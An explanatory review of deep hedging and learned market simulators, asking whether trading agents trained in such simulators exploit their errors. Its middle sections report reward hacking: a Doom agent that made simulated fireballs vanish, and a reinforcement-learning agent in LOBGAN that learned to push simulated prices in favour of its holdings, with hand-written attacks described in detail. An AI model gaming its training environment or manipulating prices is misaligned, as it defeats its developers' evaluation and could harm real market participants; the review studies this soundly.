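# Robust superhedging as a template for agents trained in learned market simulators

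## What are a hedge, a market simulator and a trained trading agent?

Robust superhedging is a method in mathematical finance for finding the least money the seller of a financial contract needs to cover whatever the contract obliges them to pay, under every market model in a chosen set. Using a set of models guards against the risk that any single one is wrong. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions through trial and feedback, faces the same risk when the decisions are trades. Practising on a live market costs money and there is only one historical record of prices, so developers often train a trading program in a simulator fitted to market data. If the simulator is wrong, the program may learn to profit from its errors. Whether superhedging offers a remedy depends on how much structure the two problems share.

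### Options, hedges and arbitrage

A derivative, or claim, is a contract whose payoff depends on traded prices. The standard example is the call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price (the strike) on a fixed date. If the share price on that date is S and the strike is K, the owner exercises the option only when S is greater than K, so the payoff is max(S − K, 0). The buyer pays the seller a premium at the start, and the seller owes the buyer the payoff. A hedge is a trading strategy meant to offset that debt. Hedging strategies are normally self-financing, which means that no money enters or leaves the portfolio after the starting capital is in place, so buying more shares requires spending the portfolio's cash or borrowing.

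The university lecture notes *An Introduction to Financial Derivatives* (Lorig, 2026) work through the simplest useful case. A stock costs 100 today and will cost either 110 or 90 at the next date. Interest is zero. A call with strike 100 therefore pays 10 if the stock rises and nothing if it falls. Suppose the seller receives 5 for the call, borrows 45 and buys half a share for 50. If the stock rises, the half share is worth 55, so the seller can repay the loan and pay the call's owner the 10 due. If the stock falls, the half share is worth 45, which repays the loan, and the seller owes nothing else. The seller calculates how many shares to hold by dividing the difference between the two payoffs by the difference between the two stock prices, (10 − 0)/(110 − 90) = ½.

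The call can't stay at any price other than 5 in this market. At 6, anyone could sell the call, hedge it for 5 and keep 1 whatever the stock did. At 4, anyone could buy the call, take the opposite position in the stock and also keep 1. Either trade is an arbitrage, which Lorig defines as a portfolio that starts with zero value, has zero probability of losing money and some probability of making it.

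### The law of prices and the law for pricing

The calculation so far does not depend on the probability that the stock rises. If that probability is 0.6, the call's expected payoff is 6, but its price is still 5 because the hedge works in both outcomes, however likely each is. The expected payoff is 5 only if the probability is one half, which is also the probability at which the stock's expected price tomorrow equals its price today.

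The probability law with this property is called a martingale measure. Under it, no traded asset has an expected gain, so no trading strategy has one either. It is used for pricing, while the statistical, or real-world, measure describes how often the stock really rises. The two measures must allow the same outcomes but can give them different probabilities. A market has no arbitrage exactly when such a martingale measure exists, a result Lorig presents as the first fundamental theorem of asset pricing.

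A market without arbitrage can still offer a positive expected profit. If a share bought at 100 rises by 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls by 10, it gains 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) but loses 10 four times in ten. A strategy like this, with a positive expected profit under a given law and a real chance of loss, is a statistical arbitrage. Statistical arbitrages usually exist under a statistical measure but never under a martingale measure. Whether a particular one is real depends entirely on whether the assumed probabilities, such as the 0.6 here, are correct.

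Exact hedging can also fail if the stock has a third possible price. If that price is 120, the call pays 20 but the old hedge produces only 5 + ½ × 20 = 15, so the seller is 5 short. If it is 100, the call pays nothing and the hedge produces 5, so the seller has 5 left over. The seller can choose only two numbers, the starting capital and the shareholding, but has three payoffs to match, so usually no exact hedge exists. The price is no longer unique either. With outcomes of 110, 100 and 90, every law that gives the rise and the fall equal chances is a martingale measure, and the call's expected payoff can lie anywhere strictly between 0 and 5. Lorig's second fundamental theorem links the two failures: every claim has an exact hedge if and only if the martingale measure is unique.

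### Measuring what the hedge leaves over

Once exact hedging fails, the seller needs a way to rank imperfect hedges. The quantity to rank is the final profit or loss, which at zero interest is premium plus trading gains minus payoff:

PL = p₀ + Σₖ δₖ (Sₖ₊₁ − Sₖ) − Z

Here p₀ is the premium, Sₖ the stock price at trading date k, δₖ the number of shares the hedger holds from date k to date k + 1, and Z the payoff. The hedger may use only what is known at date k to choose δₖ. In the two-outcome example, the formula gives 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 after a rise and 5 − 5 − 0 = 0 after a fall. *Deep Hedging* (Buehler, Gonon and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the training method described below, also subtracts the cost of each trade.

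Superhedging requires enough starting capital to keep PL from falling below zero in any outcome. Most practical methods tolerate some losses and quantify them with a risk measure, which can be read as the cash that would make an uncertain result acceptable. Buehler and colleagues use convex risk measures, which are defined by three conditions: a better result never needs more cash, the risk of a blend of two positions is no greater than the same blend of their separate risks, and adding a sum of cash lowers the risk by that sum.

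One such measure is CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average loss over a fixed worst fraction of outcomes. When the fraction is the whole, CVaR is simply the expected loss; as it shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst loss possible. For a worst fraction a, it also equals the smallest value, over all numbers w, of

w + E[max(−PL − w, 0)] / a

where E is the expected value. The second form looks less natural, but it turns a statement about a tail into an ordinary average over simulated paths, which a computer can minimise.

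Another route goes through exponential utility, which scores a result x as −exp(−λx), so that losses weigh more and more heavily as they grow. The parameter λ sets the aversion to risk. Converting expected utility back into money gives the entropic risk:

(1/λ) log E[exp(−λ PL)]

If a rise and a fall are equally likely, a seller who accepts 5 for the call and does not hedge either gains 5 or loses 5, with an average of zero. CVaR over the worst half of outcomes is 5. Entropic risk is about 1.2 when λ is 0.1 and about 4.3 when λ is 1.

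These are all averages under some probability law, so an error in the law passes into them, whereas the exact hedge in the two-outcome market needed no probabilities. Statistical arbitrage makes the dependence worse. If the chance of a rise is 0.6 and the trader cares only about expected profit, every extra share adds 2 to that profit, so no finite position is best. Buehler and colleagues call a market "irrelevant" when a trader can lower the chosen risk measure without limit like this, which can happen even in markets with no arbitrage in the strict sense. They also price a claim as the extra cash that leaves the seller as well off selling the claim as not selling it, because a trader who owes nothing may still gain from trading.

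### Turning a hedge into a trained policy

Reinforcement learning describes the same activity in different terms. An agent observes a state (the date, the prices and its current holdings) and takes an action (a new holding). Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. A reward scores the outcome, and a transition model gives the probabilities of the next state. When an agent trains in a simulator, the simulator is the transition model.

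In deep hedging, the hedge is literally a trained agent. Buehler and colleagues let a neural network choose each δₖ from the market information at that date and the previous holding. A simulator draws a batch of price paths, the network trades along each one, and the formula above gives a profit or loss per path. The risk measure condenses these into one number. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower that number, and the cycle repeats on fresh paths. *Equal Risk Pricing of Derivatives with Deep Hedging (2020)* describes the method as deep reinforcement learning, as do Buehler and colleagues. It is an unusually easy case because the profit formula is known, so the chain rule directly gives the effect of each trade on the result. Many reinforcement-learning methods have to estimate that effect from rewards.

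In the original experiments, the agent traded a stock and a variance swap, a contract whose value follows the stock's variance, once a day for 30 days. It used a separate small network for each date. The paths came from the Heston model, a standard model in which volatility itself moves at random. With transaction costs, the learned strategy outperformed the textbook hedge, which assumes there are none. Buehler and colleagues also proved that as the networks grow, the lowest risk they can reach converges to the lowest risk possible under any permitted strategy. They give no general guarantee that gradient descent finds those networks, and cite only common experience.

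The training algorithm used only sampled paths, not the Heston equations, so the method is easy to move to another simulator. But the convergence result therefore concerns the law that generated those paths, and a real market may follow a different one. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) starts from the resulting risk that a policy has a low loss on its training paths but remains exposed to market behaviour that those paths represent poorly.

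### Where the practice paths come from

The oldest simulators, such as the Heston model, are equations with a handful of parameters. Buehler, Murray and colleagues (2021) fit another such model, a vector autoregression, in a later paper with the same main title, *Deep Hedging*. It computes the next stock return and the next set of option volatilities as a linear function of their last two values plus random noise. Anyone can inspect such a model and read off the average return, or drift, that it assigns to the stock.

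Generative networks are more flexible but lack that transparency. The same 2021 paper uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial market data, a second is trained to distinguish it from real data, and each improves against the other. The resulting simulator is a black box that produces paths on demand, with no formula for their probability distribution. Drift is a particular concern. Buehler and colleagues note in that paper that the S&P 500 had risen over the preceding ten years, so a machine trained on that record would identify holding the market and selling puts (options to sell at a fixed price) as a winning strategy. An agent trained on such data to hedge a claim ends up combining a hedge with a bet on the estimated drift.

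Order-flow foundation models simulate markets in more detail, generating the individual orders from which prices arise. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues at J.P. Morgan (2026) trained a 524-million-parameter transformer, the architecture behind language models, on more than 10 billion tokens of trading data from over 9,000 US stocks. Each token encodes one event: the time since the last event, the price relative to the market, the volume, whether the order buys or sells, and whether a trader is placing or cancelling it. The model predicts a probability for each of 16,384 possible tokens and draws one. A conventional program matches the resulting order against those already waiting, updates the price and feeds the new state back for the next prediction. For returns over intervals of 10 to 120 seconds, TradeFM's simulated distribution was two to three times closer to the real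 one than that of a standard statistical model of order arrivals. However, the statistical model was closer for bid-ask spreads on both of the paper's distance measures.

Any forecaster that gives probabilities for the next value can become a simulator through the same loop of drawing a value, appending it to the history and forecasting again. TradeFM and the vector autoregression both run this way, so the categories overlap. A forecast error at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

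### Prices that ignore the agent and prices that respond

In the 110/90 example, the stock goes to 110 or 90 whether or not the seller buys half a share. A simulator like this is non-reactive, meaning the agent's trades change its own profit but not the probability distribution of prices. That may be accurate enough for a small hedge in a busy market. But it leaves out the main difficulty for an agent whose task is execution, which means selling a large block of shares in pieces at the best price, because large sell orders use up the available buy orders and push the price down.

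*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to test a strategy, each with a flaw. Market replay uses real recorded data, but the market barely adapts to the strategy's trades. Interactive simulation uses artificial traders who respond to current prices, but it is unclear whether the resulting market is realistic. The first flaw is common. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) notes that many studies train agents in environments that ignore the impact of the agents' own trades, which lets the agents trade unrealistically often and inflates the results of tests on past data.

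A simulator can respond to an agent's trades in several ways. Buehler and colleagues (2018) sketch a simple method that shifts the current price in proportion to the agent's latest trade, then draws the next price from that shifted starting point. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models (2025)* separately simulates an order's direct effect, which is the liquidity it consumes, and its indirect effect, which is how other participants react. The indirect effect can be large. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders (2025)*, which averages over 10,000 simulations, a large sell order that only waited in the order book pushed the price down much further when some of the artificial traders responded to imbalances between buyers and sellers. In TradeFM, injecting extra buy orders raised the simulated price, and injecting extra sell orders lowered it. TradeFM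 has been proposed for training execution agents but has not yet been validated for that use.

A reactive simulator avoids the error of ignoring how the market responds to the agent's orders, but it can get that response wrong for any order the agent might place, including orders unlike any in the data. Like a non-reactive simulator, it can also be wrong about how prices move.

Training in a learned simulator optimizes an agent for the simulator's probability law. The training score counts profit the agent would also make in the real market together with profit that exists only because the simulator is wrong, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone. The problem is to train the agent to perform well across a set of market models wide enough to include the real market, without making this protection so expensive that the agent is no longer worth using.

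## Do trading agents exploit the errors of learned simulators?

At least one trading agent has exploited the errors of a learned simulator. In a 2023 study, a small reinforcement-learning agent trained inside a learned simulator of a stock exchange learned to push the simulated price in favour of the shares it held. Such direct evidence is scarce, and almost none comes from live trading. A training score mixes real profit with profit from the simulator's errors, so detecting exploitation requires a second measurement, such as running the finished agent in the real environment. That is expensive in finance, and the clearest measurement comes from a video game.

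### A precedent from a video game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a level of the game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and fitted a neural network that predicts the next compressed image of the scene and whether the player dies. The agent trained only in an imitation of the game, produced by sampling from this network step by step.

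In early experiments, the agent found a way to move that stopped the monsters in the learned simulator from firing at all in some rounds. It could also move in ways that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, which controls the randomness of each predicted step, and tested each trained agent over 100 rounds of the real game.

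| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The two agents with nearly perfect training scores did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The best agent in the real game had a mediocre training score. Tricks don't explain all of the gap between training and real scores. At a temperature of 0.10, the imitation monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had nothing to learn or exploit. More randomness made tricks harder to find, but too much made the imitation too hard to learn from.

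Agents in other settings have also found loopholes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including cases where a system broke the intended constraints of its training environment. The accounts were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

### Two kinds of realism

*Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) gives the earliest detailed demonstration in trading that a strategy can exploit a learned simulator's errors. It studies LOBGAN, a simulator of a limit order book, which is an exchange's list of orders waiting to trade. A limit order names a price and waits in the book until another trader accepts it. A market order trades at once against the best waiting orders. The best bid is the highest price among waiting buy orders,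 the best ask is the lowest price among waiting sell orders, and the spread is the gap between them.

LOBGAN is a generative adversarial network whose generator receives random noise and a summary of the last 30 seconds of the market, and outputs the next order. The summary contains the spread, the volume waiting in the book, recent price changes, the balance between buyers and sellers in recent trades, and the book imbalance:

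imbalance = V_bid / (V_bid + V_ask)

Here V_bid and V_ask are the volumes waiting at the best bid and best ask. The ratio is 0.5 when the volumes are equal and approaches 1 as waiting buy orders outweigh waiting sell orders. LOBGAN also receives the same ratio for the top five price levels. An agent's own orders change these quantities, which is how LOBGAN reacts to the agent.

Coletta and colleagues separate two standards for such a simulator. Realism in isolation means its output has the statistical properties of a real market when it runs by itself. Interactive realism means it also responds realistically when an outside agent places orders. Market replay meets the first standard perfectly but fails the second because it doesn't respond to the agent's orders at all. Researchers had mostly judged learned simulators by realism in isolation, and LOBGAN did well on it.

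The results on the second standard were mixed. When a program bought steadily with market orders for five minutes, the simulated price rose, then fell back and settled at about two-thirds of its peak gain, which matches the pattern found in empirical studies. But a large buy order waiting in the book moved the price more than the market orders did, which Coletta and colleagues had not expected. They traced part of this effect to the imbalance at the best prices. To isolate that part, they ran 60 simulated markets of 20 minutes each, then repeated the runs with one input at a time held unusually low or high. The simulated price drifted upwards when they held the imbalance input high.

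Imbalance also helps predict the next price move in real markets, and large limit orders do shift prices. LOBGAN's response was therefore in the right direction but apparently the wrong size, an error that a check of realism in isolation would be unlikely to reveal.

### Three attacks and a learned policy

Coletta and colleagues wrote three strategies to attack LOBGAN. Each starts and ends with no shares, so its final profit is entirely cash.

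The simplest is a naive market maker. Market makers keep both buy and sell orders in the book and earn the spread when both sides trade. Their main risk is inventory, because orders may fill mostly on one side before the price moves against the position. The naive version ignored this risk and placed equal orders at a fixed distance from the market, refreshing them every five seconds, yet it made steady profits across a range of distances. It failed only when it quoted at the best prices, where it traded so often that it built up a large position and paid heavily to close it. Coletta and colleagues object only to how easily it made money, since real market makers are also profitable.

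The next strategy targets book imbalance. It keeps a buy order for 200 shares one tick (the smallest price step) from the best bid, and a sell order for 20 shares one tick from the best ask. The large order tilts the imbalance towards buyers, and LOBGAN responds with orders that push the price up. Meanwhile the buy order keeps filling, so the strategy accumulates shares as they gain value. After ten minutes it sells everything with a market order, and the sale costs less than the strategy gained from the price rise. Without the small sell order, the strategy acquires too many shares and the price moves too fast for other buy orders to fill in behind it, which makes the final sale expensive. A variant that used market orders also pushed the price up, but the cost of selling cancelled the gain.

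The last attack uses a flaw outside the neural network, in the program that converts its output into orders. LOBGAN generates an order's distance from the best price on the same side of the book, and the program turns that distance into a price. If the best ask is 101 and the tick is 1, a simulated sell order one tick back from the best ask goes in at 102. If the agent first places a small sell order at 99, the same simulated order goes in at 100. One small order therefore lowers the price of every later simulated sell order. The agent also keeps a sell order for 300 shares in the book, sells shares it does not own, and buys them back after the price has fallen. This strategy was also consistently profitable.

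Coletta and colleagues then trained a reinforcement-learning agent in LOBGAN without telling it about any of these weaknesses. The agent observed only its inventory and the spread, and chose among 15 ways to place orders. It learned a mixture of the first two attacks. When the spread was wide, it quoted on both sides like the naive market maker. When it held many shares, it placed a large buy order two ticks from the best bid and its sell order five ticks from the best ask, which pushed up the price of the shares it owned. When it owed shares, it placed only a large sell order, which pushed the price down. A cautious market maker instead adjusts its quotes to shrink its position.

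The experiment's design made this easier in one respect, because the researchers had added six one-sided placements to a standard set of nine, and the agent used one of those six when it owed shares. But the placement it used when it held shares was already in the standard set. None of the 15 placements put an order inside the spread, so the agent could not discover the pricing flaw.

Coletta and colleagues ran the strategies only in LOBGAN, not in a real market, so their claim that the profits are unrealistic is a judgement. That judgement is easy to accept for the pricing flaw, where a fixed rule lets one small order reprice all later ones. It is less certain for the naive market maker, whose profits in a real market nobody measured.

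### What the repairs gained and lost

Coletta and colleagues next built three modified simulators and ran the naive market maker and the imbalance strategy in each.

| Version | Change to the inputs | Realism in isolation | Imbalance strategy | Naive market maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Good | Profits | Profits |
| v1 | Adds deeper and longer-term measures of the market | Similar, with slightly better prices | Roughly breaks even | Loses money |
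| v2 | Takes v1 and removes imbalance at the best prices | Worse: prices drift more than 20% from the open | Loses control of the price | Small loss, high variance |
| v3 | Takes v1 and measures imbalance over a randomly chosen number of price levels, one to five | Better than v2, but prices still drift by about 10% | Loses heavily | Loses heavily |

The weakness is hard to remove because the input that the agent exploited carries real information about prices. Without that input, in v2, LOBGAN generates a less realistic market. In v3, choosing the depth at random recovered some of the realism and made both attacks fail more badly. The v1 repair did not visibly reduce realism, but it protected least against the imbalance strategy.

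Two known attacks stopped working in the repaired simulators, but the simulators may still be unsafe to train in. A new agent might find a different weakness, and Coletta and colleagues don't report training a new agent in any of them. They left the pricing flaw for future work, along with a proposal to train the simulator against adversarial trading agents from the start.

Their practical advice is closer to superhedging. They recommend running a strategy separately in several simulators with different inputs and looking at the spread of results or, for the strictest test, only at the worst result. A strategy that depends on one simulator's mistake should do badly in another that does not share it. They recommend this for testing a finished strategy and did not train an agent this way.

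### Inherited error

A simulator's errors can also mislead an agent that isn't exploiting them. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) trained an agent to hedge a call option it had sold, then tested it on market data. An option's delta is the rate at which its price changes with the stock price, and its vega is the rate at which its price changes with implied volatility, the volatility consistent with current option prices. The seller can offset delta by holding the stock, but offsetting vega requires another option. The agent could therefore trade both the S&P 500 index and a second call with a later expiry.

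Colombi and colleagues fitted the Heston model separately to each of 251 trading days in 2018 and generated 360,000 training episodes of 60 days each. Transaction costs were 0.01% of the value traded for the index and 1% for the option. The reward was each day's profit minus a penalty proportional to its square, which discourages large swings in either direction. The agent's only inputs were prices, its holdings and the time left on each option, so the same policy could run on market data without adjustment.

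The test used 1,193 episodes built from S&P 500 option quotes between 2019 and 2022. Colombi and colleagues compared the agent with two common hedging rules based on the Black-Scholes formula. The delta hedge trades only the index, and the delta-vega hedge trades the index and the second option. The table gives the standard deviation of total profit and loss, as a percentage of the initial index level, and the average number of units of the second option held per option sold.

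| Strategy | Standard deviation, simulated | Standard deviation, market data | Second option held, simulated | Second option held, market data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta hedge | 1.286 | 1.174 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta-vega hedge | 0.582 | 0.560 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Trained agent | 0.481 | 0.484 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The agent kept almost all of its advantage when tested on market data. Its average loss in the worst 5% of episodes was 0.97%, compared with 1.84% for the delta-vega hedge and 4.78% for the delta hedge. The 1,193 episodes come from only 15 separate time windows, so the effective sample is smaller than the episode count suggests, and Colombi and colleagues do not treat the differences in average profit as statistically significant.

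The agent consistently held more of the second option than the delta-vega rule required, and the Heston model explains why. In that model, volatility tends to return to a long-run level, so a sudden change affects the implied volatility of a short-dated option more than that of a long-dated one. Offsetting the change therefore takes more of the long-dated option than the delta-vega rule prescribes, because the rule assumes that both implied volatilities move equally. In the simulated test, the Heston model's own hedge held 0.96 units on average. The agent, which also had to limit trading costs, held an amount between that and the rule's. On market data, it again held more than the rule required.

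Whether the habit helped depended on the year. In 2020, when markets were turbulent, the agent's standard deviation was 0.72%, against 1.03% for the delta-vega hedge. The agent's was higher than the hedge's in both 2021 (0.38% against 0.26%) and 2022 (0.46% against 0.37%). Colombi and colleagues conclude that an agent is likely to share the shortcomings of the model that trained it. They measured the inherited holdings directly, but the claim about shortcomings is an inference, and each yearly comparison rests on three or four time windows.

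This is inherited error, which differs from exploitation. The hedging agent learned roughly what would be right if the Heston model were right, so it inherited the model's mistakes. In LOBGAN, the simulator's mistake was the source of profit, so training led the agent to exploit it. A developer can look for inherited error by comparing the agent's behaviour with the model's known solution, as Colombi and colleagues did. Exploitation is more likely to show up as a high training score that collapses elsewhere. This sign is not conclusive, because the Doom agent's score also collapsed at the lowest temperature, where the fault was entirely the simulator's.

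The hedging study also gave its agent little to exploit. Colombi and colleagues generated the training paths under a martingale measure, so the agent could not profit from drift, which other hedging agents do try to exploit. Its trades had no effect on simulated prices, so it could not push them as the LOBGAN agent did. The Heston model also has only five parameters, far fewer than a neural network fitted to order data. The successful transfer is therefore encouraging for simulators of this restricted kind, but it is little evidence about agents trained in reactive, learned ones.

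### Newer cases and the shortage of live evidence

Other recent trading work contains hints of the same problem but no equally direct case. Hudson River Trading's *Intern Spotlight* (2026), a blog post from an algorithmic trading firm, describes agents that learned when to buy or sell a fixed quantity of stock over a day in a simulator built from historical data. One training method, soft actor-critic, produced a policy in which small changes in market conditions caused abrupt jumps in the amount traded. The project team could find no economic reason for the jumps and considered overfitting to noise the most likely explanation. Starting each episode from a random state did not remove the jumps. A second method, proximal policy optimisation, gave smoother behaviour and more profit. Even the erratic policy beat a hand-written rule in the final comparison, so profit alone did not reveal the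 defect. Fitting to noise is a milder fault than the one in LOBGAN, because this agent did not manipulate the simulator's response.

*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work has turned to interactive simulators for both training and testing to escape the limits of market replay. This common practice can hide exploitation, because an agent that profits from a simulator's error will earn the same false profit when tested on the same simulator.

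One study, *OOM-RL* (Liu and Chen, 2026), follows a strategy from simulation to real money. Liu and Chen used language models to help develop a stock-trading system and ran it with their own capital for 20 months. In simulation, the system settled on a strategy that traded daily in less liquid Chinese stocks, turned over its capital 67 times a year and appeared highly profitable. In live trading, fees and unfavourable prices cost about 0.08% per trade, and Liu and Chen report that these costs wiped out the simulated advantage. At that turnover, the costs come to roughly 5% of capital a year, or 11% if the turnover figure counts only one side of each trade. The live account trailed its benchmark index by an annualised 37 percentage points over the first 73 trading days, so these costs can explain only part of the shortfall.

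In this case, simulated profit disappeared in a live market because the simulation left out trading costs. The case does not test a learned simulator. Liu and Chen also state that they did not update the language models' parameters through reinforcement learning, and the researchers themselves moved the system to weekly trading after the losses.

None of these studies took an agent that had exploited a learned simulator and traded it live. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a wider review of public research up to August 2026, found few audited records of AI systems trading real capital. Reports of simulated tests also often omit basic information. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 studies of trading agents built on language models and found that only 47 clearly reported the trading costs they assumed.

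## Would a more accurate simulator prevent exploitation?

A more accurate simulator usually leaves less false profit for an agent to find, but accuracy alone does not prevent exploitation. Picking the best of many strategies favours those whose profits the simulator overstates, even when its errors are random. Researchers proved in 2026 that almost any error in a simulator reverses the order of some pair of strategies. The usual accuracy tests measure how closely a simulator imitates past data, not how it behaves when an agent trains against it.

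### How selection creates false profits

Suppose a developer tests 100 trading strategies in a simulator and picks the one with the highest estimated profit. All of them would make zero profit in the real market, and each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5, so the simulator overstates the chosen strategy's profit by about 2.5 on average. The average overstatement is about 0.85 with three strategies and about 3.2 with 1,000.

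Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to the article's figures. They recommend using Bayes' rule to pull each estimate towards what the developer expected before the test. If the true profits are normally distributed around zero and vary as widely as the errors, a strategy with an estimated profit of 2.5 has an expected true profit of 1.25. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) correct for the same bias in tests of trading strategies on past data, using a version of the Sharpe ratio that allows for the number of strategies the researcher tried. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

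Accuracy helps a good deal against random errors. If their standard deviation falls by half, the best of 100 worthless strategies looks only 1.25 too good instead of 2.5, and the developer would have to try about two million to reach 2.5 again. Reinforcement learning weakens this protection because each training step, instead of trying a random strategy, changes the policy in a direction that should raise the simulated score, whether the gain is real or false. The agent can also multiply a false profit by trading more shares, until trading costs, risk or a position limit stops it.

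### Reversed rankings

Inflated profits need not lead to a bad choice. If a simulator doubles the profit of every strategy, the best strategy in the simulator is still the best in the market. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by order. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π in the market and J′(π) for the same quantity in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

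J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π)

If the simulator puts the chance that the stock rises from 100 to 110, rather than falling to 90, at 0.6, buying a share earns 2 on average in the simulator. If the true chance is 0.55, buying earns 1 on average, so the simulator doubles the profit but still correctly ranks buying above doing nothing. If the true chance is 0.45, buying loses 1 on average, so the simulator wrongly ranks buying above doing nothing. Only the second case is exploitation under this definition, although the training score is too high in both.

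An inaccurate simulator can still rank every policy correctly when there is a single bet, but almost never when there are several. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that two transition models are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless the models rank all the policies in the same order (equivalent) or every policy earns the same under one of them (trivial). An open set here means some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities.

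The proof compares the gradients of expected reward in the market and in the simulator. The gradient at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises expected reward fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises expected reward in the simulator and lowers it in the market. The policies before and after that change are a reversed pair.

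An agent can exploit a simulator that is wrong about only one stock. Suppose stocks X and Y each earn 1 per share on average in the market, while in the simulator X earns 2 and Y earns 1. Both stocks are profitable in the simulator, as they are in the market. But an agent that replaces three shares of Y with two shares of X gains 1 in the simulator (4 − 3) and loses 1 in the market (2 − 3). If the simulator had doubled both profits, no swap would gain in the simulator and lose in the market.

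The remaining possibility is that the two gradients point the same way throughout the open set. With finitely many states and actions, expected reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so gradients that point the same way on a small region do so across the whole space of policies. The policies then have the same order under both models, so the models are equivalent, which is one of the exceptions.

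Reversals can occur even among policies that a competent agent might learn, because the theorem also covers the set of policies whose expected reward is within some tolerance of the best. That set contains an open set too, since a small enough change to a policy barely changes its reward. If a developer could restrict the agent to policies that are nearly optimal in the market, a reversal could reduce expected reward by no more than the tolerance. In practice the developer can only tell which policies are nearly optimal in the simulator, and two policies with almost equal scores there may earn very different amounts in the market.

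The theorem does not apply when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition under which such a list is safe. Where the theorem does apply, it proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will lead an agent to the worse policy or that the loss would be large.

### How far ahead an agent can plan

Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a tolerance ε to separate small reversals from serious ones. A reversal counts only if one policy is better by more than ε in the market and the other is better by more than ε in the simulator. They then calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before such a reversal becomes possible.

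The calculation needs a measure of model error. For any state and action, compare the probabilities that the two models give to each set of possible next states, and take the largest difference. The model error δ is the largest such difference over all states and actions. The planning horizon comes from the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most

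H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The table gives this safe horizon for a tolerance of 0.5, which is half the largest reward available in one step.

| Model error δ | Safe effective horizon, in steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 7.8 |
| 0.001 | 23 |
| 0.0001 | 71 |

Cutting the simulator's error by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. When the error δ is small, the horizon is roughly √(ε/δ), so planning ten times further ahead requires a simulator about 100 times more accurate. A horizon of 390 steps, one for each minute of the US trading day, would require an error of about three in a million.

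The formula rests on an existing bound for the error in a single policy's reward. At effective horizon h, the expected rewards of any policy under the two models differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal larger than ε in both models requires the errors for the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. No such reversal can occur if B is at most ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon.

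No better general formula is possible, because Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct a case that reaches the limit. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it enters a state that gives no reward and has no exit. One action is safe, the other leads to that state with probability δ, and the simulator swaps the two. With an error of 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100, an agent that picks the action that is safe in the simulator has a predicted total reward of 100 but receives about 50.

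Most cases are milder, and the damage depends on where the model's errors lie as well as on their size. In one of the paper's three-state examples, with an effective horizon of 10 and a model error of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, compared with the formula's limit of 8.52. In another, the error was 0.81 but the largest reversal was 0.66, so this model was less exploitable despite being less accurate.

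The numbers do not apply directly to trading simulators. The results assume finitely many states and actions, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave continuous ones to future work. The formula also requires the largest error over every state and action, which past trading records cannot provide because some of those actions are orders nobody has ever placed.

### Good rankings can fail after training

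Simulators often rank policies well because an error that affects two policies equally cancels out when a developer compares them. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two simulated robot tasks. They trained 45 policies per task in the true environment, then scored each in a learned simulator. The rank correlation between simulated and true scores, which is 1 when the orders match exactly, was 0.96 on one task and 0.80 on the other.

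They then trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside the learned simulator. Rankings reversed 30% and 20% of the time, and true scores fell by an average of 22 and 29 points. Simulated scores also fell on average, whereas the usual pattern is a rising training score and a falling true one. But they fell by less, so much of the damage didn't show up in the simulator. One policy's true score dropped from 329 to 150 while its simulated score rose from 372 to 373. A simulator that ranks independently trained policies well can therefore be a poor guide once an agent trains inside it.

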